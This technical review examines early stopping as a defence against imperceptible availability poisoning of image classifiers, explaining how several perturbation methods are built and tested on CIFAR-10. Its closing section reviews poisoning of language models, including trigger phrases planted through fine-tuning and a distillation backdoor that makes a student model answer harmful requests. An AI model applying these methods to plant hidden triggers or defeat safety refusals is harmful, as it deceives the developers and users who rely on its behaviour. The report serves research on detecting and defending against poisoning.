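# Early stopping as a defence against imperceptible availability poisoning

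## Background: poisoned training sets and early stopping

Availability poisoning alters training data so that a machine-learning model trained on it performs badly on clean data in general. The data here are images, and the alterations are too small for a person to see. Early stopping is a much older practice in which the person training a model periodically checks it on images held back from training and keeps the version that did best. It can defend against poisoning because a model trained on poisoned images often improves at recognising clean ones for a while before it gets worse. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, called early stopping "the simplest and most practical mitigation" for this kind of poisoning.

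### Training an image classifier

An image classifier is a function with a large number of adjustable values, its weights. It takes in the pixel values of an image and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. Training usually starts from random weights. At each step the training program runs a small batch of labelled images through the classifier, measures the error with a loss function, and computes the gradient, which gives the direction of change in the weights that would raise the loss fastest. It then moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

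$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L(f_\theta(x), y)$$

Here θ stands for the weights, f_θ(x) for the classifier's output on image x, y for the correct label and L for the loss, averaged over the batch. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. With ten classes, a model that assigns equal probability to each has a loss of about 2.3 per image. The loss is about 0.5 if the model assigns 61% to the correct class, and zero if it assigns 100%. The training loss is the average loss over the training images, and an epoch is one full pass through those images.

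The goal of training is accuracy on new images, and a low training loss is only a means to it. Practitioners therefore split their data into three sets. They compute gradients on the training set. They keep the validation set out of the weight updates and use it to make decisions about training, such as how long it should run. They should use the test set for neither purpose, because choosing a setting by its test score gives an overly optimistic estimate of how the model will perform on other data. In research on availability poisoning, the test images are clean. Below, "final test accuracy" means accuracy on these images at the end of the planned run, and "peak test accuracy" means the highest accuracy at any checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) that the researchers evaluated during the run.

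Most of the evidence comes from one small dataset, CIFAR-10. It has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). The images fall into ten classes, including cats, frogs, ships and trucks. The test set has 1,000 images per class, so random guessing scores 10%. There is no official validation set, so researchers who want one have to take it from the training images, which is awkward when an attacker has perturbed all of them.

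The standard model is ResNet-18, from a family of networks that *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced to make deep networks easier to train. It has 17 convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image to pick up local patterns, and a last layer that turns the result into class scores. Its distinctive connections carry the input of each pair of layers around the pair and add it to the output, so the layers need only learn a correction. The paper calls these "shortcut connections". They are unrelated to the shortcuts in the poisoning literature, which are features that predict the labels in the training data but not in clean data. The 18-layer version was designed for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and the paper used other depths on CIFAR-10, but poisoning researchers use ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10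 as well. Trained there on clean images, it reaches about 95% accuracy, according to *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021), so results in this field fall between roughly 10% and 95%.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained ResNet-18 for 100 epochs in batches of 128 images, or about 390 steps per epoch and 39,000 in all. They started with a learning rate of 0.1 and cut it to 0.01 at epoch 50. The higher rate changes the weights quickly and the lower rate then lets them settle, so a model saved in the first half of such a run has been trained only at the higher rate.

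### What the poisoner does

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) distinguishes availability poisoning, which degrades a model on all inputs, from two narrower kinds. Targeted poisoning changes the model's prediction on a few chosen examples. Backdoor poisoning plants a trigger. In the original 2017 demonstration, researchers stuck a small patch on some training images and relabelled them as a class of their choice, and the trained model then assigned any image with the patch to that class.

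A backdoored model still does well on images without the trigger, so Huang and colleagues ruled out backdoors as a way to keep others from using data. Early stopping is also a poor fit for backdoors, because accuracy on clean validation images reveals little about whether a trigger exists. Availability poisoning does lower that accuracy, which early stopping tracks. NIST notes that a trainer can usually detect such poisoning by monitoring ordinary performance measures, though that requires some clean data to measure on.

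Early availability attacks were cruder. NIST describes one in which attackers filled spam with words from legitimate mail, so that a spam filter trained on it began to block real messages. Another simple attack is to mislabel training examples, but this may require changing a large share of the labels. Imperceptible poisoning leaves every label correct and every image looking normal, but Huang and colleagues used one kind of perturbation on every training image to cut the final test accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from about 95% to about 20%.

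Papers across the field use similar threat models, meaning assumptions about what the poisoner can and cannot do. The poisoner gets the images once, before training, and replaces each image x_i with x_i + δ_i, where no entry of δ_i may exceed 8/255 in either direction. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1, so this limit is about 3% of the range, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. It applies to each value separately, so all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image (32 by 32 pixels in three colours) may shift at once. Huang and colleagues took the figure from earlier work on adversarial examples, which had treated changes of this size as imperceptible. Some methods use a different kind of limit. The benchmark *APBench* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2023) includes two that limit the overall size of the perturbation and one that alters a single pixel.

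The poisoner has no say in the training. Someone else chooses the network, the learning rate and the number of epochs, and the poisoner cannot revise the images afterwards. Qin and colleagues write the poisoner's aim as a problem with one optimisation inside another:

$$\max_{\delta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{test}}}\, L(f_{\theta^*(\delta)}(x), y) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(\delta) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i L(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i), y_i)$$

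The poisoner looks for perturbations that make a model do as badly as possible on clean test images once its weights fit the perturbed training set as well as possible. The inner problem, fitting the weights, assumes that training continues until the best fit is reached, but a trainer can stop earlier. A dataset perturbed in this way, usually in every example, is called an unlearnable dataset.

Most experiments perturb the whole training set, which is the case most favourable to the poisoner. Huang and colleagues motivated their method with people who upload photographs of themselves, and stated that such a person controls only part of the eventual training set, but their main comparison perturbed all of it. Qin and colleagues perturbed between 20% and 80% of CIFAR-10 and found that the poisoning lost most of its effect when the perturbed share was small, presumably because the model could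 learn from the remaining clean images. Partial protection can still be useful to the owner. According to *When Priors Backfire* (2026), adding perturbed images to clean ones raises accuracy only a little, so the model learns little from the perturbed images. But the model as a whole works, so the trainer has a much smaller loss of accuracy to avoid by stopping early.

### Who is attacking whom

The words "attack" and "defence" can mislead because their meanings vary between papers in this field. Huang and colleagues call the person who perturbs images to prevent their unauthorised use the "defender". Qin and colleagues also present the perturbations as a protection of privacy, but they call the person who adds them the "attacker". Their "defender" is the person who trains a model on the perturbed images and tries to recover its accuracy. In *A Survey on Unlearnable Data*, Li, Chen and colleagues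 (2025) distinguish unlearnable data from availability poisoning mainly by intent, which is protection for the first and sabotage for the second. They concede that the technique could also serve anti-competitive or malicious ends.

The survey *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026) classes availability-poisoning perturbations as "proactive protection", while *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (2026) aims to undo them.

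Someone who stops training early to get around a perturbation may be an engineer whose web-scraped dataset somebody has sabotaged, or may work for a company building face recognition from photographs it had no permission to use. The mathematics does not depend on intent, and the perturbations and training curve could be identical in both cases. This report therefore uses "poisoner" for whoever perturbs the data and "trainer" for whoever trains on it. It uses "defence" for a measure the trainer takes, whether or not the trainer is in the right.

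### Early stopping

Early stopping began as a remedy for overfitting, in which a network keeps improving on its training examples while it gets worse on new ones. Prechelt (1998) set out the textbook procedure in *Automatic Early Stopping Using Cross Validation*. The trainer splits off a validation set, trains on the rest of the data, and measures the validation error every few epochs. As soon as the error is higher than at the previous check, the trainer stops and keeps the weights from that check.

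Real validation curves have too many local minima for this to work as stated. Prechelt showed one with 16 local minima before serious overfitting began at about epoch 400. Validation error was lowest at epoch 205. Stopping just after the first deep minimum, at epoch 45, would have left the error 1.1% higher but saved most of the training time. Practical versions of early stopping handle local minima in one of two ways.

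The online textbook chapter *Generalization in Deep Learning*, from Dive into Deep Learning, defines a patience criterion as a rule that ends training when the validation error has not fallen by more than some small amount for a set number of epochs. This saves computing time but risks stopping during a plateau, when further training would have reduced the error. Prechelt measured this trade-off with 14 stopping rules on 12 learning problems, in 1,296 training runs. The slowest rules lowered test error by about 4% relative to the fastest and took about four times as long. His networks had at most 32 units in a hidden layer, so the exact figures may not carry over to a ResNet.

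The alternative is to complete the planned run, saving checkpoints along the way, and then choose the one with the best validation accuracy. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues use "early stopping" in this sense. This version saves no time because training does not stop early, but it cannot miss an improvement late in the planned run, as a patience rule can. The two versions are easy to combine. For every stopping rule in Prechelt's study, training returned the weights with the lowest validation error up to the stopping point, which requires only one spare copy of the weights.

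Both versions assume that error on the validation set is a fair guide to error in real use. Prechelt warned that overfitting can go unnoticed when the validation images are not representative. In ordinary training, this happens through bad luck or a small sample. A validation set taken from an unlearnable dataset, however, carries the poisoner's perturbations, so a model that has learned to use them can score well on it while failing on clean images.

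Sandoval-Segura and colleagues call early stopping "passive" because, they argue, a trainer who has never heard of poisoning would choose the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy anyway, and would need no new code, network or data. This probably overstates how common that practice is. According to Dive into Deep Learning, early stopping is crucial when labels are noisy but tends to bring no significant gain when they are accurate and the classes are truly separable. An unlearnable dataset has correct labels and normal-looking pictures, so an unsuspecting trainer would assume it was the second kind, and may well use a fixed schedule and keep the final model. Kaiming He and colleagues, for example, used 5,000 held-out CIFAR-10 images to set the length of training at 64,000 steps, and someone who copies that schedule has no need to compare checkpoints.

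## How the perturbations are made

The two-level objective given earlier, in which the poisoner chooses perturbations and the trainer then fits a model to them, is hard to solve because its lower level is a whole training run. In practice the trainer ends up with the weights θ_T that result from T steps on the perturbed images:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, \nabla_\theta L_t(\theta_t, \delta), \quad t = 0, \dots, T-1$$

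Here L_t is the average loss on the perturbed images in batch t.

To improve δ by following a gradient, the poisoner would have to know how a slight change to one pixel of one training image alters the final weights. Such a change affects every step whose batch contains the image and, through the weights, every later step. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, call the direct approach intractable for neural networks because each update to δ would require running the whole training procedure and tracing the gradient back through it. With the 39,000-step schedule described earlier, 250 updates would take almost ten million training steps. The result would also be specific to one network, one set of starting weights and one order of batches, and the poisoner does not know which of these the trainer will use.

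For simple models such as support vector machines, an attacker can solve the lower level of the two-level problem exactly. For deep networks, researchers have tried approximations. Perturbations made by simulating only a few training steps had little effect. In Fowl and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, a method designed to make the training gradients vanish left ResNet-18 with 84% accuracy, and one designed to point those gradients in a harmful direction left it with 54%. A third method, which trains a separate network to produce the perturbations, reduced accuracy to 31% but needs five to seven days of GPU time. Most experiments on early stopping use methods that replace the two-level problem with an easier one. Some lower the loss of a surrogate model on the training images, others raise it, and the synthetic patterns don't use a surrogate.

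### Gradient steps on the pixels

The methods that use a surrogate all rely on projected gradient descent, a standard way of making adversarial examples. It reverses the roles in training: the weights stay fixed, and the gradient is with respect to the pixel values:

$$x'_{k+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x'_k \mp \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x'_k), y))\big)$$

The minus sign lowers the loss and the plus sign raises it. Because the update uses only the sign of the gradient, every pixel value moves by the same amount α, up or down. The projection Π_ε then limits each value's total change from the original image to ε, the perturbation budget.

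For separate perturbations on each image, Huang and colleagues use an ε of 8/255, an α of a tenth of that, and 20 steps. A pixel value can move up to 16/255 over those steps, just enough to cross the allowed range from one end to the other. Other papers use between 10 and 250 steps, often shrinking α to match so that the total distance stays the same.

### Error-minimising noise

Huang and colleagues started from the idea that a model learns little from an example it already classifies correctly. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the correct class's score is the predicted probability of that class minus one. Its magnitude is therefore 0.9 when a ten-class model gives every class equal probability, and 0.01 when the model gives the correct class a probability of 99%. If a perturbation could bring the loss on an image close to zero, the image would hardly change the weights.

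The difficulty is that "already gets right" depends on the model, and the trainer's model does not exist yet. Huang and colleagues use a ResNet-18 surrogate and adjust its weights and the perturbations together, with both working to lower the same loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \; \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x_i + \delta_i), y_i)$$

For the sample-wise form, in which every image has its own perturbation, the procedure on CIFAR-10 is as follows.

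1. Train the surrogate on ten batches of perturbed images, leaving the perturbations as they are.
2. Freeze the surrogate, go through all the images, and take 20 descent steps on each one's pixels to lower its loss.
3. Measure the surrogate's error rate on the perturbed images. If it is below 1%, stop and release the images. Otherwise go back to step 1.

The class-wise form uses one perturbation for each class and updates it on one image after another, so that small changes from all the images accumulate. It takes only one descent step per image, to keep the perturbation from fitting any particular image. It uses a fifth of the training images and stops once the error rate falls below 10%.

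The ten-batch limit keeps the surrogate close to untrained, so most of the reduction in error has to come from the perturbations. Huang and colleagues specify that the surrogate should get far fewer steps between perturbation updates than normal training would give it. A surrogate trained for long would presumably learn to recognise the pictures themselves, and could then reach a low error with perturbations that contribute very little.

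A rough calculation suggests that the surrogate gets very little training. One round of step 2 takes about as much computing as 20 epochs of training. Huang and colleagues put the computing for the whole sample-wise procedure at roughly 60% of a normal training run, which for them was 60 epochs. If the two figures are comparable, the procedure runs for about two rounds, which train the surrogate on some 20 batches. The real number could be several times higher and still be a small fraction of one epoch.

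Other researchers have not always kept to this recipe. Fu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, reimplemented error-minimising noise with a surrogate that trains for 5,000 steps, about 13 epochs, and updates its weights after every batch. The poisoner computes the released perturbations at the end. ResNet-18 reached a final test accuracy of 13% when trained on this version, against 20% on the original and 33% on the copy that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues made for their study of learning speed, using Huang and colleagues' code. The three groups also trained their final models differently, so the surrogate may not explain the gap. Still, papers that report results for "error-minimising noise" do not all use the same perturbations.

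The perturbations bring the surrogate's loss close to zero, but the trainer's model starts from random weights, and its loss on these images starts near 2.3, as usual. Before that loss can fall, the model has to learn the connection between perturbation and label. The explanation that there is "nothing" to learn can therefore be misleading, and Huang and colleagues also state that they aim for the model to learn this connection.

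### Error-maximising noise

Fowl and colleagues went in the opposite direction. They trained a ResNet-18 surrogate on clean CIFAR-10 images for 40 epochs, froze it, and made each training image into an adversarial example against it, keeping the original label. This replaces the two-level problem with a search against a fixed model:

$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \sum_i L(f_{\theta^*}(x_i + \delta_i), y_i)$$

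Here θ* denotes the surrogate's weights. Each image gets 250 steps of projected gradient descent, now with the plus sign. The procedure also applies random crops and similar changes during the search, so that the perturbation still works after the trainer applies them. Because the surrogate never changes, the poisoner can process images one at a time as they arrive, which suits a social media company better than a method that needs the full dataset at once.

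This is the untargeted form, in which any wrong prediction by the surrogate will do. The targeted form lowers the loss for a wrong label g(y_i), chosen in advance, instead of raising the loss for the true label y_i. The function g maps every class to a different one. For CIFAR-10, Fowl and colleagues moved each class three places down the list, so the target label was frog for cats, truck for frogs and cat for aeroplanes.

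On CIFAR-10 the two forms are about equally harmful, with final accuracies of 6.3% for the untargeted and 7.3% for the targeted. On ImageNet the final accuracies were 37% for the untargeted and 1.5% for the targeted. Fowl and colleagues suspect that with 1,000 classes, the untargeted search pushes most images into a few of them, and a feature that appears in images of many classes doesn't help a model tell those classes apart.

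An image that fools one model can also ruin the training of another. For example, a perturbed cat labelled "cat" looks ordinary to a person, but the perturbation contains faint patterns that the surrogate has learned to classify as frogs. A new model trained on such images learns to associate frog patterns with the label "cat", so it classifies clean frogs as cats. It also classifies clean cats as aeroplanes, because the training images labelled "aeroplane" contained cat patterns.

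Fowl and colleagues tested this account and found that, as predicted, the new model confused the same classes that the attack had made the surrogate confuse. Because these mistakes are systematic, accuracy can fall below the 10% expected from random guessing. They also found that ResNet-18 correctly classified 99.99% of the perturbed training images, but only 6% of the same images without their perturbations.

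In the most direct test, the researchers relabelled each perturbed image with the surrogate's prediction. Accuracy on clean test images rose from 6% to between 76% and 79%, depending on whether the label was a single class or the full set of probabilities. The perturbed images therefore contain plenty of useful information, but it is paired with the wrong labels. To check whether the surrogate's labels could pass on what it had learned regardless of the images, the researchers also trained on pictures of house numbers labelled by the surrogate, and accuracy reached only about 30%. Relabelling is no help to a real trainer, who would need the clean data to train the surrogate.

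The choice of surrogate also matters. When Fowl and colleagues used an adversarially trained one, which relied less on fragile patterns, ResNet-18 still reached 82% accuracy after training on the resulting images. Increasing the number of steps from 50 to 250 lowered accuracy from 17% to 6%. This may partly explain why Huang and colleagues, who used 20 steps, concluded that sample-wise error-maximising noise does not prevent learning.

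Error-minimising noise in its original form comes from a surrogate model early in its training, when it has seen only a few batches, all of them perturbed. The surrogate for error-maximising noise has trained for 40 epochs on clean images and recognises them well.

### Coloured regions and low-frequency patterns

The poisoner may be able to generate a perturbation by rule if the trainer's model only needs a simple pattern that goes with the label. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tried two kinds of class-wise synthetic perturbation, based on evidence that convolutional networks are biased towards local features and low frequencies.

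A region perturbation is a grid of flat coloured squares. With 16 regions, a 32 by 32 pixel image divides into a four-by-four grid of squares, each 8 pixels wide. For each square, the poisoner draws three random bits, one each for red, green and blue. A one sets the perturbation in that channel to +8/255, and a zero sets it to −8/255.

Suppose the bits for the top left square of the "frog" pattern are 1, 0, 0. Every pixel in that square then gains eight brightness steps of red and loses eight each of green and blue, so a pixel with values (120, 130, 90) becomes (128, 122, 82). If the next square's bits are 0, 1, 1, a pixel with the same original colour becomes (112, 138, 98). The poisoner adds this pattern to all 5,000 frog images and generates a new one for trucks. The 3,072 values of a class's perturbation are determined by 48 random bits. The patterns for two classes differ on average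 in half of those bits, so about 1,500 values differ by 16 steps out of 255 each.

There must be enough regions to give each class a different pattern. A single region has three bits and so only eight possible colours, so at least two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes must share a colour. This is presumably part of the reason final accuracy was 75% with one region but 11% with four. With 1,024 regions, every pixel has its own colour, and the pattern is the same as class-wise random noise.

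The poisoner makes low-frequency noise with the discrete cosine transform, which describes an image as a weighted sum of cosine waves, from a flat tone to the finest ripple. The poisoner draws random weights for the n by n lowest-frequency waves in each colour channel, sets the rest to zero, and converts the result back into pixels. Setting n = 2 takes 12 random numbers and gives a smooth wash of colour across the image, while n = 8 takes 192 and gives smaller blotches. These patterns reduced final accuracy less than the regions did, leaving it between 29% and 49%.

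### Autoregressive noise

An obvious weakness of class-wise patterns is that every image of a class carries the same one. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, gave every image its own synthetic perturbation while keeping a simple signal for the class. The perturbations within a class all follow the same rule, which relates each value to its neighbours.

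A one-dimensional example shows the principle. Suppose each number in a sequence is the average of the previous two. Starting from 4 and 2, this rule gives 3, 2.5, 2.75 and so on, and different starting numbers give a different sequence. A filter with the weights (0.5, 0.5, −1), slid along a sequence, can check whether it follows the rule. On 4, 2, 3 the filter gives 2 + 1 − 3 = 0, and it gives zero at every other position too. On a sequence from a different rule, such as 4, 2, 1, it gives 2 + 1 − 1 = 2. The filter can therefore identify the rule whatever the starting numbers are.

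In two dimensions, the rule works inside a 3 by 3 window and computes the bottom right value from the other eight:

$$x_t = \beta_1 x_{t-1} + \beta_2 x_{t-2} + \dots + \beta_8 x_{t-8}$$

The poisoner fills the first two rows and columns of a 36 by 36 grid with random numbers, then slides the window from left to right and top to bottom until the grid is full. The poisoner then discards the first four rows and columns, which removes the random start and leaves a 32 by 32 pattern. Each class has a separate rule for each of the three colour channels, so ten classes need 30 rules.

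The matching filter is a 3 by 3 grid containing the eight coefficients, with −1 in the last position. A convolutional layer consists of filters like this, so a network can in principle detect the pattern in its first layer. To demonstrate this, the researchers set the weights of a three-layer network by hand instead of training it, and gave it 5,000 perturbations from each of ten rules, without the images. The network classified all of them correctly.

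A random search finds the coefficients. It scales each candidate set to sum to one, so that the filter also gives zero on flat areas of a picture, and rejects sets that produce diverging values or patterns too similar to those of rules already accepted. The search for ten rules took about 11 hours on one processor. The poisoner can reuse the rules, and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues applied the same ones to three datasets.

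The autoregressive paper fixes the overall length of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of its squared values) at 1, instead of using the usual limit of 8/255 on each value. Spread evenly over 3,072 values, a length of 1 would be 4.6/255 each, while a perturbation that used the full 8/255 everywhere would have a length of about 1.7. The autoregressive budget is therefore smaller overall, but single values can exceed 8/255. When the researchers shrank whole patterns until the largest value fitted the usual limit, final accuracy rose from about 12% to 20%. Clipping only the large values would have broken the rule that makes the pattern detectable.

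### Robust and stable error-minimising noise

A trainer who suspects poisoning can use adversarial training, which slightly changes each batch of images to raise the loss, then trains the model on the changed batch. This teaches the model to ignore small, fragile patterns. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, it removed almost all the effect of error-minimising noise. With changes of up to 4/255, ResNet-18 reached 88.6% accuracy on the perturbed data and 89.5% on clean data.

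Fu and colleagues responded with robust error-minimising noise (REM), which builds a simulated version of this trainer into the search:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \; \min_{\|\delta_i\| \le \rho_u} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau} \; \max_{\|a_i\| \le \rho_a} L(f_\theta(\tau(x_i + \delta_i) + a_i), y_i)$$

In the formula, a_i is the change the simulated trainer makes to raise the loss, and τ is a random transformation that represents cropping and flipping. The poisoner looks for a perturbation δ_i that keeps the loss low despite both, while the surrogate's weights θ adapt as they do in ordinary error-minimising noise.

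For each batch, the algorithm takes ten steps to improve the perturbations. At each step, it draws five random transformations, runs ten steps of the simulated adversary for each one, averages the five resulting gradients and moves the perturbations. After the tenth step, it runs the adversary once more and updates the surrogate's weights. One update to the surrogate therefore takes more than 500 gradient computations, compared with about 11 for ordinary error-minimising noise in Fu and colleagues' implementation. After 5,000 of these updates, the poisoner uses the surrogate to compute the final perturbations.

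The budget ρ_u has to be larger than the simulated adversary's limit ρ_a, because otherwise the adversary could subtract the perturbation and restore the clean image. Fu and colleagues mostly used 8/255 for ρ_u and 4/255 for ρ_a. Against a trainer who did adversarial training at 4/255, REM lowered accuracy to 48%. REM needed the random transformations to do this, and without them accuracy was 89%. The added robustness makes REM less effective against ordinary training, where its perturbations left 27% accuracy, about twice as much as plain error-minimising noise.

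Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Unlearnable Example*, tested which part of REM makes its perturbations protective. REM uses a simulated adversary both when it improves the perturbations and when it trains the surrogate. The team removed the adversary from each step in turn and adversarially trained ResNet-18 on the results. With the adversary in both steps, accuracy was 47%. Removing it from the surrogate's training raised accuracy to 88%, which left almost no protection. Removing it from the perturbation step lowered accuracy to 38%, which means that the part of REM that takes the most computation had been weakening the protection.

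Liu and colleagues' stable error-minimising noise (SEM) still trains the surrogate model against adversarial changes, but uses random noise of the same size when optimising the perturbations. This lowered accuracy further, to 30%. They suggest that perturbations fitted to worst-case changes work only against a narrow set of them, and that random noise is more varied. Their evidence for this explanation is a correlation across saved stages of one procedure on CIFAR-10, so it is less well supported than the result of the removal experiment.

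Both methods plan for a trainer who changes the images. Neither objective includes one who stops early.

### Class-wise and sample-wise forms

Almost any pattern works if it is applied to a whole class. In Fowl and colleagues' comparison, ResNet-18 still reached 91% accuracy with random noise that differed from image to image. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used the same random noise for all images in a class and got 12%. Noise shared in this way identifies the class perfectly, so a model can use it whatever it looks like. An owner can also add a class-wise pattern to a new photograph immediately, without running a search.

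A class-wise perturbation is easier to expose than a sample-wise one. Every image in the class carries the same perturbation, so the average of the images is the average clean image plus the full perturbation. With 5,000 images, the average clean image is a smooth blur, so a sharp perturbation stands out and a trainer can subtract it. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues give this as their reason for concentrating on sample-wise perturbations.

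Class-wise patterns withstand some kinds of image processing better than sample-wise ones. When Huang and colleagues trained on blends of random pairs of images (Mixup), accuracy rose to 59% on their sample-wise noise but only to 18% on the class-wise noise. They attributed the difference to sample-wise noise having no explicit link to the label, but the two may still be linked. In a two-dimensional plot in the autoregressive paper, the sample-wise error-minimising perturbations formed clearly separated clusters, more distinct than those of the autoregressive perturbations. Separate searches against the same surrogate seem to arrive at similar patterns for images of the same class.

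### Cost and visibility

Region and low-frequency patterns take almost no time to make. Published times for the other perturbations on CIFAR-10 range from under half an hour to almost a day.

| Perturbation | Surrogate | Time | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | 5,000 steps on perturbed images | 0.4 hours | Fu and colleagues |
| Error-maximising, targeted | Trained on clean images, then frozen | 0.5 hours | Fu and colleagues |
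| REM | 5,000 adversarial steps on perturbed images | 22.6 hours | Fu and colleagues |
| SEM | Adversarial training on perturbed images | 6 hours | Liu and colleagues |
| Autoregressive | None | 11 hours, once, without a GPU | Sandoval-Segura and colleagues |

These times depend heavily on the set-up. Fowl and colleagues reported that error-maximising noise took about six hours on four GPUs, including training the surrogate, and estimated that using a ready-made surrogate and a single attempt per image would make this about eight times faster. Huang and colleagues put the time for class-wise error-minimising noise at about 10% of a normal training run, a sixth of the time for sample-wise noise.

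All of these methods count as imperceptible, but the budget limits the size of the change and barely constrains its shape. Liu and colleagues compared several on photographs of faces. A patch pattern that closely resembles the 16-region noise made the pictures look like mosaics, and error-minimising and error-maximising noise made them noticeably darker. REM and SEM mostly changed the edges, where a difference is harder to see. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues point out a faint blue checked pattern in the background of one of their own autoregressive examples, a picture of a horse. Region noise is probably also easiest to see on plain backgrounds, because neighbouring squares can differ by 16 brightness steps along a straight line.

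## The argument for stopping early

Early stopping as a defence predates unlearnable datasets. The idea comes from research on wrong labels and on poisoning that alters a small number of training examples. In both cases, models tend to learn what most of the data have in common before they learn the exceptions.

### Why exceptions can take longer to learn

Suppose 250 of the 5,000 frog images in CIFAR-10 are labelled "truck". At the start of training the model gives every class a probability of 10%, so each image contributes a gradient of magnitude 0.9 on the score of its labelled class. The 4,750 correctly labelled images add up to 4,275 and the mislabelled ones to 225, so the model learns to classify the images as frogs. Once it assigns 99% to "frog" for all 5,000 images, the correctly labelled ones contribute only about 48 and the mislabelled ones about 248, so most of the remaining gradient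 comes from the mistakes. Nothing about the mislabelled images marks them as trucks, so the model has to memorise them one by one. If training stops before that stage, the model has learned mostly from the correct labels. Dive into Deep Learning describes the same order, with networks tending to fit correctly labelled data first and mislabelled data later.

Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (*Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, 2020) applied this to poisoned text. They trained RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They added up to 50 poisoned examples to the 67,439 training examples, to make the model classify any sentence that mentioned "James Bond: No Time to Die" as positive. With 50 poisoned examples that contained the title, the attack succeeded on every negative test sentence, while accuracy on ordinary sentences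 fell by at most 0.1 points. Validation accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off, but the attack's success rate climbed slowly, so a trainer could limit the damage by stopping sooner.

The defence meant stopping sooner than ordinary early stopping would. In these experiments, training already ended when validation accuracy peaked, and the attack had succeeded by then. Stopping before the peak reduces accuracy somewhat, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that there is no good criterion for how early to stop, because a trainer who doesn't know about the attack can't measure its success.

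Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, measured the trade-off between resistance to poisoning and accuracy. Instruction tuning is further training on many tasks phrased as instructions. Their model had 3 billion parameters and trained on ten datasets of about 500 examples each. These examples included 100 negative texts that mentioned James Bond and were labelled "positive". After ten epochs, the model misclassified 92.8% of negative texts about Bond in tasks it had not trained on. After two epochs it misclassified 21.4%, and its ordinary validation accuracy was 4.5 points lower. Some of the 21.4% may be mistakes caused by too little training. Training for all ten epochs at a tenth of the learning rate was worse than stopping after two, with 29.9% misclassified and a loss of 8 points in validation accuracy.

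The training loss also indicates when the model learned the poisoned examples. After two epochs, half of them were among the 6.3% of training examples with the highest loss. After six epochs, removing half of them would have required discarding the 53.2% with the highest loss, which is no better than discarding examples at random.

More recent work has found late learning in other kinds of training. *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (Luo, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studied a method in which a "student" language model writes answers and a "teacher" model gives it feedback on each word. The teacher refused harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. A 3-billion-parameter student trained on 10 poisoned prompts and 1,000 clean ones gave harmful answers to almost no triggered requests after 8 epochs, but to about 67% after 16. Its behaviour without the trigger hardly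 changed, so an ordinary safety test would have given no reason to stop at epoch 8. With more poisoned prompts, the student generally learned the backdoor earlier.

The number of poisoned examples the model has seen may matter more than the number of epochs. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a trigger phrase produce gibberish at every size, although the largest models read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred documents were too few. If about 250 are enough, an attack that spreads 5,000 evenly through the data would work within the first 5% of training. Stopping early would then protect the model only if training ended before the model had learned much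 else.

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) derives a mathematical relationship between training time and the effect of poison. It compares a clean run with one in which a small share ε of the data is poisoned, using a linear approximation of training. After training time T, the weights φ of the two runs differ by

$$\phi_\varepsilon(T) - \phi_0(T) = \varepsilon\,\psi(T) + o(\varepsilon)$$

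where ψ(T) is the direction and size of the shift per unit of poison, and o(ε) is an error that becomes negligible as ε shrinks. The shift grows as a power of T. Stopping sooner therefore makes it smaller, though on this account the poison affects the weights from early on and there is no sharp boundary between safe and unsafe training times.

### Backdoors that models learn first

Models learn many image backdoors in the opposite order, fitting the poisoned images before the clean ones. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine backdoor attacks. In every case, the loss on the backdoored images fell much faster than the loss on clean ones, and for six of the attacks it was almost zero after two epochs. The loss on backdoored images also fell faster when more of the data was poisoned. They therefore looked for poison among the examples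 with the lowest loss early in training, whereas Wan and colleagues looked among those with the highest.

The benchmark *BackdoorBench* (2024) found the same order in most of its tests, and models learned stronger poisoning faster. But with BadNets, a patch attack from 2017, the loss sometimes fell more slowly on poisoned images than on clean ones, although the model learned those backdoors well in the end. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) still treats faster learning of poisoned images as the general rule, though it notes that some harmless images end training with a loss just as low.

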